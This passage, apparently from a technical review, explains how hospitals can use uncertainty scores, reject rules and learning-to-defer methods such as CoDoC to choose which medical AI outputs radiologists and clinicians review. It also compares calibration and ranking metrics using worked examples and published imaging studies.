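Laboratories that test for cervical cancer had a similar problem in the 1990s. A cytologist searches a Pap test slide for abnormal cells, and a wrong "negative" can leave disease untreated. US rules required laboratories to review at least 10% of the cases they had called negative. The review combined randomly selected cases with cases from patients at higher than average risk.

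The FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) records that in September 1995 the agency approved a machine for rescreening slides that a cytologist had already classified as normal. According to In Vivo (1996), a trade publication, the machine could replace the random part of the review, and the Health Care Financing Administration, which set the federal laboratory rules, confirmed this in March 1996. Laboratories still had to review high-risk patients separately. The machine scored each slide by how likely it was to be abnormal, and people rescreened the slides above a preset score, roughly the top tenth.

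This comes close to the value rule. Every slide in the pool had the same answer, "negative", so the probability that a slide was abnormal was also the probability that its answer was wrong. Ranking by the machine's own entropy would have worked badly, because a slide with a 0.5 probability of abnormality has higher entropy than one with 0.9, even though the 0.9 slide is much more likely to have the wrong answer. Likewise, a hospital that uses a second model to monitor a commercial tool should rank outputs by the second model's estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong, rather than by its entropy.

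In *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, which describes the situation in December 1997, the CDC expected AutoPap and a rival device to reduce missed abnormalities but not eliminate them. It listed cost, limited availability and operators' inexperience as drawbacks. The FDA later approved AutoPap for first screening as well. In that role, it could identify up to 25% of slides as normal, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA approves NeoPath's AutoPap primary Pap smear screening*.

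### A fixed threshold or a fixed number

A hospital can check every case whose value is above some threshold, or a fixed number of cases each day. The usual starting point for thresholds is Chow's 1970 rejection rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that work with the cost-based model of rejection, although Chow (1957) had already given separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a design for machines that read printed characters.

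Chow's rule treats every error as costing 1 and every rejection as costing t. The model answers if its top probability is above 1 − t, and otherwise passes the case to a person. For a yes-or-no question, it passes on every case where

t ≤ p ≤ 1 − t

With t = 0.2, a person sees the cases between 0.2 and 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the exact probability makes no difference outside that range. The model gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. If t covers only the reviewer's time, Chow's rule is the same as the value rule when all errors are equally harmful and the reviewer always corrects them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets t vary from case to case, so a hospital could allow for scans that take longer to read.

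With the costs from the example, the band becomes lopsided. A "no bleed" is worth checking when 20 × 0.9 × p is more than 0.5, or p is above about 0.03. A "bleed" is worth checking only when p is below about 0.44, and the tool never answers "bleed" when p is that low. The radiologist should therefore check many "no bleed" answers and no "bleed" answers. Separate thresholds can also help when the probabilities are faulty. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and proposed a threshold for each class.

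The separate limits that Fang and colleagues chose do the opposite, since they set a higher bar for doubting a "no bleed" than a "bleed". If a missed bleed is weighted at 20 and a check at 0.5, even the unanimous "no bleed" answers in their test set, which were wrong about 12% of the time, would be worth checking if radiologists corrected about one in five of the errors. That correction rate may be optimistic, since most of the errors were on hard scans.

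A threshold, unlike a fixed number, gives the radiologist more cases to check on busy days. Suppose it flags 10% of scans and each check takes three minutes. On a day with 200 scans, the radiologist has 20 to check, which takes an hour. On a day with 400 scans, the radiologist has 40 to check. If there is still only an hour for checking, half of them wait or all of them get a hurried look. Hurrying lowers the chance of correction for every case in the queue. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) cites a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 readings, when the average was 50.

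Checking a fixed number of scans each day keeps the workload steady, but the cutoff for review then changes from day to day. If staff always check the top 20, they check 5% of the scans on the busy day and skip 20 that they would have checked under the threshold. On a quiet day with 100 scans, they check 20%, including some that aren't worth the time.

Chow's analysis gives a way to estimate how many errors the skipped checks would have found. On a curve of errors against rejections, the slope at any point equals the threshold, so earlier rejections remove more errors than later ones. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates this result. If the probabilities are accurate and reviewers correct every error, 100 extra checks near a threshold of 0.4 remove about 40 errors, and 100 near a threshold of 0.1 remove about 10. On a busy day, the radiologist's time is scarcer, which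 favors a higher threshold, but a missed bleed may also do more harm because a scan low on the reading list waits longer.

Staff can't reliably choose the day's top 20 cases at 9 a.m. because they don't know what the afternoon's scans will look like. Nguyen and colleagues make this objection to any method that has to score all the cases before it defers one. The problem doesn't arise in an audit of last month's outputs. For checks before treatment, staff can keep a running queue and take the waiting case that is most valuable to review whenever a reviewer is free.

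### Learning when the reviewer does better

Chow's rule takes no account of how good the reviewer is at a particular kind of case. Learning to defer does, by training on the reviewer's past decisions as well as on the right answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or the expert's. The training penalises the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. If all mistakes cost the same and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to defer whenever

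P(expert is right | case) > P(model is right | case)

A case should go to an expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, even if the model's uncertainty is low. For example, if the model is 95% likely to be right on a case and an expert is right on 99% of such cases, the expert should review it. A case on which the model is only 60% likely to be right should still stay with the model if the expert is right on 55% of such cases.

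The difference between the two probabilities equals the chance that the expert fixes a wrong answer minus the chance that the expert makes a right one wrong. The value rule above leaves out these new errors. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of correct answers. For scan B, the expected harm from overturning a true "bleed" is 0.55 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.55, which exceeds the check's value of 0.41, so checking B would do more harm than good even before counting the radiologist's time.

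*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, compared a model with doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors assessed each examination. Both the doctors and the model made more errors on cases where the model was uncertain, but on the least certain cases the doctors made fewer errors than the model. A queue ranked by the model's uncertainty would therefore have put cases at the top that were hard for the reviewers too, but still worth passing to them.

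Konuk and colleagues then counted the errors made by both the model and the doctors as the model referred more cases. The combined result improved at first, then got worse as doctors began to receive cases that the model handled better than they did. A measure that counts only the cases the model keeps would miss this decline, and its score would be best if the model kept none. Combined accuracy peaked when doctors took 5% of cases with one method and 40% with another. The main test set had only 278 patients, so the exact figures are uncertain.

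### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial tool together with a rejector. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system called CoDoC for tools that the user cannot modify. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC needs only the tool's confidence score, and it works in four steps:

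1. Collect past cases with the tool's score, the clinician's decision and the reference label.
2. Estimate how the tool and the clinician perform at each score, smoothing the estimates across nearby scores.
3. Choose how much weight to give to finding disease and how much to avoiding false alarms, and calculate the clinician's advantage over the tool at each score.
4. Defer new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage.

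The smoothing matters when there are few past cases. Without it, many pairs of cut-offs can fit a small sample equally well, and some fail on new patients. With fewer than 1,000 samples, CoDoC did better than a direct search for cut-offs, but the two gave nearly identical results on large datasets.

The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third gives an opinion where needed. When CoDoC deferred to that procedure, it cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for the procedure alone, and found 68.3% of cancers, compared with 67.6%. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

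Dvijotham and colleagues also claim better accuracy than double reading when CoDoC defers to just one reader, who sees 15% of cases. But in their results, this version found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did (64.4% against 67.6%), though it cleared slightly more healthy women (96.5% against 96.1%). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. All the readings came from old records, so we can't tell from them how readers would behave if they saw only the deferred cases.

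CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the tool raised more false alarms than the human reader did. The confidence score evidently carried some information about where the reader did better.

In the tuberculosis evaluation, some tools' confidence scores gave almost no help in deciding which cases to send to radiologists. CoDoC chose between radiologists and each of five commercial tools that read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, with a sputum test as the reference. It improved on three of the tools but not on the two most accurate ones. To see whether a better rule would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two tools alone. A hospital using either tool in the same setting would gain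 little by using the tool's confidence score to send cases to radiologists, however carefully it chose the threshold.

A hospital can run this analysis before it sets up a review queue, but it needs reference labels for past cases. The labels for the English women took more than three years of follow-up.

### Missing opinions and limited workloads

Standard learning to defer also requires every expert to give an opinion on every training case, which few radiology departments could arrange. Nguyen and colleagues developed a method that lets each expert label only some of the cases. It repeatedly estimates the missing opinions and which expert, or the AI, best suits each case, then retrains its models on those estimates. Only the experts' opinions can be missing, and the method still needs the correct answer for every training case.

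Their method also sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the AI. Other approaches try to control the workload by adding a penalty during training. In one test where the AI was meant to receive 20% of cases, it received none with a small penalty and all of them with a large one. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a setting in between that worked.

In a test on tissue images, limiting the experts' shares of cases reduced accuracy only slightly. The three experts were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of cases, and the AI on 82%. The AI handled about a quarter of the cases. Without the limits, the system sent 46% of all cases to the best expert and reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 96.4% when the work was divided evenly. The test used answers the experts had already recorded, so it did not account for fatigue, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

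Reviewers' rotas and skills also change after the system is trained. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that learns as cases arrive and allows experts to come and go. They prove that its total extra loss over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average extra loss per case shrinks over time. But the method learns from feedback on its choices, and a hospital that waits months for reference labels would wait as long for that feedback.

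## Calibration and ranking quality are different properties

If every error does the same harm and every check takes the same time, staff need only the order of the error probabilities to build a review queue. If harms differ, or if the hospital wants to know how many errors remain, the probabilities must also be accurate, so that outputs with a stated 10% chance of error are wrong one time in ten. An uncertainty score can rank outputs correctly but give inaccurate probabilities, or the reverse, so researchers measure the two properties separately.

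Suppose a tool has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and staff have time to check 100 of them.

### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all outputs with a stated error probability of e, a share e is wrong. Researchers usually work with confidence, which is one minus the error probability, and the most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

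ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of outputs in bin m, and n is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by 5 percentage points on average. The result depends on the choice of bins, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel. For example, if half the outputs in a 90% bin are right 80% of the time and the other half are always right, the bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy.

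The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (e_i − y_i)²

Here e_i is the stated error probability of output i, and y_i is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. A lower Brier score is better. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides scores of this kind into calibration error and refinement error, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone corrected all the stated probabilities. Two models can therefore have the same Brier score but different amounts of each error.

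### Measuring ranking

The simplest measure of ranking quality is the number of errors that staff find within their review budget. If they check 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random, they find about 10 errors. If they check the 100 top-ranked outputs and find 35, the ranking is 3.5 times as efficient as random checking. The 900 unchecked outputs still contain 65 errors, a rate of 7.2%, compared with 10% after random checking.

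Researchers often want a measure that doesn't depend on one hospital's budget. A common choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As staff work down the queue, this curve plots the share of wrong outputs they have reached against the share of right outputs they have reached. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

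AUROC_f = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right)

The f in AUROC_f stands for failure and distinguishes it from the ordinary AUROC, which measures how well a tool separates patients with a disease from those without it. A vendor can quote a high AUROC for a tool whose AUROC_f is poor.

AUROC_f also counts parts of the queue that staff never reach. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are errors, and a score ranks 50 of them above every correct output and the other 50 below every correct output. Its AUROC_f is 0.5, the same as for a random order, but staff who check the top 100 outputs find 50 errors, compared with about 10 in a random order. The other 50 are confident errors, which staff would find only by checking almost everything.

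The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among unchecked outputs (selective risk) against the share of outputs left unchecked (coverage). For the ranking that finds 35 errors, selective risk at 90% coverage is 7.2%. With a perfect ranking, it would be zero up to 90% coverage and then rise to 10% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers with this ideal curve. They point out that poor ranking is only one reason for falling short of it, since some cases are so ambiguous that no score could separate the errors from the correct outputs.

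The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended it as the main measure because it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well the confidence score finds them. However, AURC weights the most confident errors heavily. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that each error has a weight of −ln(1 − r), where r is the share of outputs with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, while one that is more confident than 99.9% of outputs has a weight of 6.9.

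Three of the four researchers who had recommended the AURC later argued against it, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes dividing the number of unchecked errors by all outputs, instead of by the unchecked ones only. In the example, this "generalized risk" is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%. The area under the new curve (AUGRC) is its average over all levels of coverage. Each error now has a weight of r, so the most confident error counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. When staff either find or miss each error, the area depends only on the model's accuracy (acc) and AUROC_f:

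AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, the change altered the top three on five of them. In one test on small photographs, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Radiology labels also contain mistakes, so a few wrong labels could determine which method gets the better AURC.

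Neither area under the curve replaces counting the errors found among the outputs the hospital can check. If staff check only the top-ranked tenth, they miss errors in the middle of the ranking as well as those at the bottom.

### Two constructed models

Two hypothetical models estimate the probability of error for each of the tool's 1,000 outputs. The flat model gives every output a probability of 0.10, which is the true average. The halved model gives the 100 wrong outputs a probability of 0.50 and the 900 right outputs a probability of 0. It ranks every wrong output above every right one, but it gives the wrong outputs only half their true error probability of 1.

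| Measure | Flat model | Halved model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors forecast among all 1,000 outputs | 100 | 50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| AUROC_f | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| AUGRC | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Errors found in 100 checks | About 10 | 100 |

The flat model is calibrated, but staff can't use its estimates to decide which outputs to check first. They can use the halved model's estimates to find every error, but a manager who relied on its forecast would expect half as many errors as there are.

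The halved model has a better Brier score than the flat model (0.025 versus 0.09), although its calibration is worse. The flat model's score is entirely refinement error, and the halved model's is entirely calibration error. Traub and colleagues object to using the Brier score to judge rankings because it mixes the two kinds of error.

Calibration and ranking can also differ when a model separates errors imperfectly, as real models usually do. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated 10,000 outputs from two models that always gave the same answers. The first model's confidence matched its true chance of being right. The second model's confidence was the same value squeezed into the range from 90% to 100%, so an output with a 50% chance of being right had a stated confidence of 95%. The ECE was 0.02 for the first model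 and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC_f of 0.82.

### What recalibration does to the queue

Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training if they have a set of labelled cases. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, a probability p becomes:

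p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Developers choose the T that maximises the probability of the known labels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician D. R. Cox. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularised it for neural networks and found that their calibration can get worse as they become more accurate. Temperature scaling never changes the model's most probable answer.

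For a yes-or-no model, the correction doesn't change the review queue either. It is monotone, meaning that it keeps the outputs in the same order of error probability, so staff check the same 100 outputs in the same order. Doubling the halved model's probabilities would make it perfectly calibrated without changing that order. No correction of this kind can improve the flat model's ranking, because its 1,000 identical probabilities would remain identical.

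However, rounding can damage a ranking by creating ties. When Jaeger and colleagues stored one network's outputs with 16-bit instead of 64-bit precision, its AUROC_f on small photographs fell from 0.95 to 0.69. Many high confidence scores had been rounded to exactly 1, which erased their order. A product that displays only whole percentages could cause the same problem.

Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling has no effect on finding errors, but this is strictly true only when there are two possible answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a counterexample with three. Before scaling, the top answers in two cases have probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. After scaling with T = 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now has the higher probability. Scaling lowers the first case's top probability more because its two alternatives are equally unlikely,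 while the second case has one alternative almost as likely as the top answer and one much less likely.

How much this matters is less clear. Rabanser and Papernot find that such corrections rarely change the order enough to help. But *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which covers 523 models trained on ImageNet, reports that temperature scaling improved the ranking in most cases. ImageNet models choose among 1,000 answers, so they can spread the probability not assigned to the top answer in many more ways than most clinical tools can.

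Separate corrections for each site or each answer can reorder even a queue of yes-or-no outputs. Suppose the AI is wrong half as often as predicted on scans from site A and twice as often as predicted on scans from site B. The error probability for a scan from A then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while that for a scan from B rises from 0.20 to 0.40, which moves the B scan ahead. Each correction preserves the order within its site, but the order between sites can change. The same can happen if "bleed" and "no bleed" answers get different corrections. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) uses this reordering to improve rankings, since outputs with the same calibrated confidence can still differ in their risk of error. The new order is better only if the corrections are accurate, which is hard to ensure for a site with few labelled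 cases.

Which probability the developers correct also matters. A correction can preserve the order of the bleed probabilities but change which ones are closest to 0.5, where the model is most uncertain. The table shows how three scans are affected if the tool has been overestimating bleeds and the correction halves the odds of a bleed.

| Bleed probability before | Error probability before | Bleed probability after | Error probability after |
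|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The correction reverses the order of the queue. The middle scan's probability of a bleed falls below 0.5, so the tool's answer changes from "bleed" to "no bleed". If the hospital can correct the probability but the product still displays "bleed", that answer has a 0.57 probability of being wrong, and the scan belongs at the top of the queue. Temperature scaling avoids these reversals because it adjusts probabilities symmetrically around 0.5.

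### When the numbers have to be right

A hospital needs calibrated probabilities if it uses harm values to set a review threshold. With the values in the earlier head-CT example, a "no bleed" result was worth checking when the probability of a bleed was above about 0.03. If the tool's stated probabilities are half the true ones, staff who apply that threshold will skip every scan with a true probability between 0.03 and 0.06.

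Some thresholds don't require calibration. Jaeger and colleagues note that a hospital can use past labelled cases to find the score that 20% of outputs exceed, or a cut-off that leaves no more than 5% of the unchecked outputs wrong. It can then apply that threshold to new cases, whatever the score's scale. This works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

Forecasting how many errors remain requires calibration, because the forecast is the sum of the stated error probabilities of the unchecked outputs. If staff check only 60 outputs with the halved model, whose stated probabilities are half the true rates, 40 errors remain but the forecast is 20.

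A forecast can also go wrong when staff use one score to choose which cases to check and another to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose they choose cases with the ranking that finds 35 errors, then apply the flat model to the other 900 outputs. It forecasts 90 errors, but only 65 remain, because the flat model was calibrated for all 1,000 outputs and the unchecked 900 have a lower error rate. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) describes the same effect in a commercial ranking system, where ECE rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the later auction, although the model had not changed.

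The actual probability values also matter when a hospital merges the queues of several tools. If a chest X-ray tool outputs half the true error probabilities and a head-CT tool gives accurate ones, an X-ray with a true error probability of 0.40 will appear as 0.20 and rank below a head scan at 0.30. The hospital could avoid comparing the values by checking the top 5% from each tool, but it would then check the same share of outputs from a tool that is nearly always right as from one that often fails.

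### What an overall figure can hide

A score can rank most errors well and still fail on a rare condition. Suppose the score ranks 90 of the 100 errors, all on common conditions, above every correct output, and the other 10, all on a rare condition, below every correct output. AUROC_f is 0.90, which would usually count as very good, and staff who check the top 100 outputs find 90 errors. They find none of the errors on the rare condition, and would still find none if they checked twice as many outputs.

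Overall calibration can also hide differences between patient groups. If every output has a stated error probability of 0.10, but the tool is wrong on 30% of 200 children and 5% of 800 adults, the overall error rate is exactly 10% and the ECE is zero, because the underestimated risk for children cancels out the overestimated risk for adults. A hospital can detect this by calculating the measures separately for each group, although a small group may contain too few errors for a precise estimate.

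In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) calculated separate calibration errors in this way for intensive-care patients and found severe miscalibration on individual conditions despite a low overall ECE. However, their estimate groups patients by whether they truly have the condition, which can make even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a probability of 2%. It predicts "no disease" with 98% confidence and is right 98% of the time. Among patients who have the disease, it is always wrong with 98% confidence, so the calibration error for that group is 0.98. The high error reflects a real problem, since the model misses every sick patient, but recalibration would not fix it. Grouping outputs by something staff know at the time, such as the tool's answer, the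 scanner or the patient's age, gives a fairer test of calibration.

### Comparing tools that make different numbers of errors

AUROC_f can favour a worse tool because it measures only how well each tool's uncertainty score separates that tool's own errors from its correct outputs. Suppose tool X makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and its score ranks them no better than chance. Tool Y makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Its score also ranks 50 of them no better than chance, but it puts the other 50 at the top of the review queue. Tool Y has the higher AUROC_f, although it makes twice as many errors.

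| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 50 | 100 |
| AUROC_f | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.0275 |
| Errors left after 100 checks | 45 | About 47 |

Tool Y has a much better AUROC_f only because it makes extra errors that are easy to find. Even after staff find them all, tool Y leaves slightly more errors than tool X. If staff have no time to check anything, tool Y leaves twice as many errors as tool X.

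*Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, the supplement to Konuk and colleagues' work on ovarian tumours, shows a similar pattern. Of seven methods tested on familiar hospitals and devices, the one with the highest AUROC_f (0.798) had the lowest F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, and the worst AURC.

Bernhardt and colleagues make the opposite objection to risk–coverage curves. A deep ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve may be lower even if its uncertainty score is no better at finding errors. They therefore prefer AUROC_f. Both objections are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A hospital choosing between two uncertainty scores for a tool it already has can compare their AUROC_f values fairly, because the tool makes the same errors whichever score is used. A hospital choosing between two tools should compare the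 number and seriousness of the errors each would leave after staff had checked as many outputs as they could.

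## Evidence from imaging and risk prediction

Using uncertainty to choose which outputs people review works only if wrong outputs tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Researchers can test this on past cases that have reference labels. A hospital would want the test to show how often the tool is wrong, what share of outputs people would review, and what share of the errors they would find. Few studies report all three, and many report only how well the tool does on the cases not sent for review.

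### Referring uncertain retinal images

Much of the early work used retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause them to leak and harm sight. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ranked these images by Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty and referred the most uncertain ones to a doctor. The UK's National Health Service recommends at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for this kind of screening. The networks met both targets on the remaining images after 0% to 20% of all images had been referred, depending on the network and the task.

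That made referral look practical, although at the lower end of the range some networks met the targets without referring any images. A hospital also can't tell from better results on the remaining images how many of the errors were in the referred ones.

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* by comparing several Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible versions of a network. They also tested the methods on images that differed from the training data. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the plain baseline network was trained without dropout, which weakens the comparison. Dropout during training changes the network itself, so a difference in results could come from the training or from the uncertainty score.

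### Nine scores against one probability

Bernhardt and colleagues removed this problem by training all their networks with dropout and, wherever they could, applying the different scores to the same network. Their baseline was the softmax score, which is the probability the network gives to its own answer (softmax is the function that converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities). They compared nine scores, including this one, on six sets of medical images:

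- small images of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs on CT, with 8 to 11 possible answers
- 780 breast ultrasound scans
- 26,684 chest X-rays, labelled for signs of pneumonia
- retinal photographs, with 42,670 in the test set.

None of the other eight scores consistently beat softmax. Repeating the main comparisons with two other network designs gave the same result. The scores were informative, since AUROC_f was above 0.75 on every dataset. But at a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct outputs, they still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

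Deep ensembles made fewer errors than single networks, but their uncertainty scores were no better at picking out the errors that remained. A single network was wrong on about 10% of the CT images, 16% of the colon images and 34% of the kidney images, compared with about 8%, 15% and 32% for ensembles of three networks. A developer may still have good reason to use an ensemble, because it leaves fewer errors for reviewers to catch.

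One of the nine, TrustScore, compares how far a case is from the nearest training case with the same answer and from the nearest one with a different answer. It worked well on several datasets but fell clearly behind on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features did not separate the answers as cleanly. A vendor's results for a score on one kind of image are therefore weak evidence that the score will work on another.

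Later benchmarks have mostly produced similar results. Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from four research fields on everyday photographs, wildlife pictures and tissue slides, including images that differed from the training data. Softmax was the best overall. They used AURC to judge the scores, while Bernhardt and colleagues mainly used AUROC_f, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure. A 2025 benchmark by Baur, Samek and Ma tested 13 methods on chest X-rays that could each have several findings, and Mahbub and colleagues cite it as confirming that no method is best everywhere.

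### When the model is most certain about its worst outputs

Softmax is a strong baseline for models that choose one answer, but results can be very different for models that report many findings at once. Mahbub and colleagues trained a network to report 14 findings on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on 25,596 images. Ordinary confidence had an AUROC_f of 0.40 and entropy had 0.18, both worse than random ordering. Their score, which compares the whole image with five crops, reached 0.78, and a deep ensemble reached 0.81.

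An AUROC_f of 0.18 means that the network was usually more certain on the images where it did badly. Mahbub and colleagues attribute this to the training, which gave rare findings extra weight and softened the labels so that they were never exactly 0 or 1. Entropy was still highly informative, since reversing its ranking would give an AUROC_f of 0.82, higher than the crop score's. Their best result, 0.83, came from combining entropy, confidence and two crop-based measures, and it fell to 0.79 without entropy. But they needed labelled cases to fit that combination, and a hospital without labels would not know to reverse the entropy ranking.

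The crop score result is one of the few that a hospital can translate into workload. Referring the 1,091 highest-scoring X-rays, or 4.3% of the set, caught 640 of 6,399 failures. A random selection of the same size would catch about 273. Referring 2,349 X-rays caught 1,280 failures and referring 3,732 caught 1,920, with slightly fewer failures caught per referral as the number of referrals grew.

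Mahbub and colleagues define these failures as the images with the worst quarter of Brier scores in the test set, rather than as wrong diagnoses, so the failure rate is 25% however good the model is. The cut-off was 0.561 and the median image scored 0.517, so some "failures" were only slightly worse than a typical output. Removing the most uncertain 20% of images had a small effect on diagnosis, raising the network's average AUROC for detecting disease from 0.808 to 0.814.

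Another threshold was meant to miss no more than 5% of the images that showed disease. With two other network designs, it sent 96% and 98% of all X-rays to a person, which would save almost no work.

### Five networks watching a brain-bleed tool

All these scores need at least the model's probabilities, but the agreement score from Fang and colleagues' preprint needs only the commercial tool's answer, which it compares with the answers of five outside networks. It is also one of the few scores tested on an FDA-cleared product, and the preprint gives enough detail to count the errors.

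The tool was wrong on 592 of 2,919 head scans, or 20%. At least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of those, and all five agreed with it on the other 138. At least one also disagreed on 848 scans where the tool was right. If radiologists reviewed every scan with any disagreement, they would read 1,302 scans (45%) and see 77% of the errors. A random sample of the same size would include about 264 errors, or 45% of the total. The tool would be wrong on 8.5% of the scans the radiologists skipped.

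Most of the review workload falls on the "no bleed" answers. If "positive" and "negative" refer to the tool's answers, as assumed before, radiologists would review 1,112 of 2,076 "no bleed" answers, including 415 of the 532 missed bleeds. They would also review 190 of 843 "bleed" answers, including 39 of the 60 false alarms.

Bleeds are much less common in most departments than in this test set. If the networks still agreed as often on scans with a bleed, and as often on scans without one, the review rule would select about 45% of scans in each setting but find far fewer errors. Radiologists would review about four scans for every error they saw in the emergency department, and about twelve among outpatients.

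Fang and colleagues used a narrower rule, with the separate limits for "bleed" and "no bleed" answers described earlier. They assumed that radiologists would correct the errors among the marked scans. For each setting, they reported the relative improvement in accuracy and the rate of false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the monitor marked as doubtful.

These percentages have different bases, so comparing them directly is misleading. They are consistent if the improvement is a percentage of correct answers of the same kind and the false-alarm rate is a percentage of all scans. For example, the tool gives about 30 correct "bleed" answers per 1,000 outpatient scans, so a 38% improvement means about 11 corrected errors. The last two columns use this method to convert all the figures to numbers per 1,000 scans.

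| Setting | Tool's answer | Relative improvement | False-alarm rate | Errors marked | Correct outputs marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Emergency | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| Inpatient | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Inpatient | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| Outpatient | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| Outpatient | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

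The preprint contradicts itself about the "no bleed" answers. It first limits the net benefit to the emergency setting, then states that false alarms did not exceed the gains in the other two settings. In its outpatient figures, however, the false-alarm rate of 1.4% exceeds the gain of 0.41%.

Even so, the outpatient checks may be worthwhile. Radiologists would check 18 "no bleed" scans, 4 of which contain missed bleeds. With the illustrative values used earlier, 20 units of harm for a missed bleed and 0.5 for a check, the checks would total 9 units. Correcting only one in five of the missed bleeds would still prevent 16 units of harm. The narrow rule's main weakness is that it leaves most errors unmarked. Among outpatients, it marks only about 15 of the 56 errors, and 16 of the 20 missed bleeds go unmarked.

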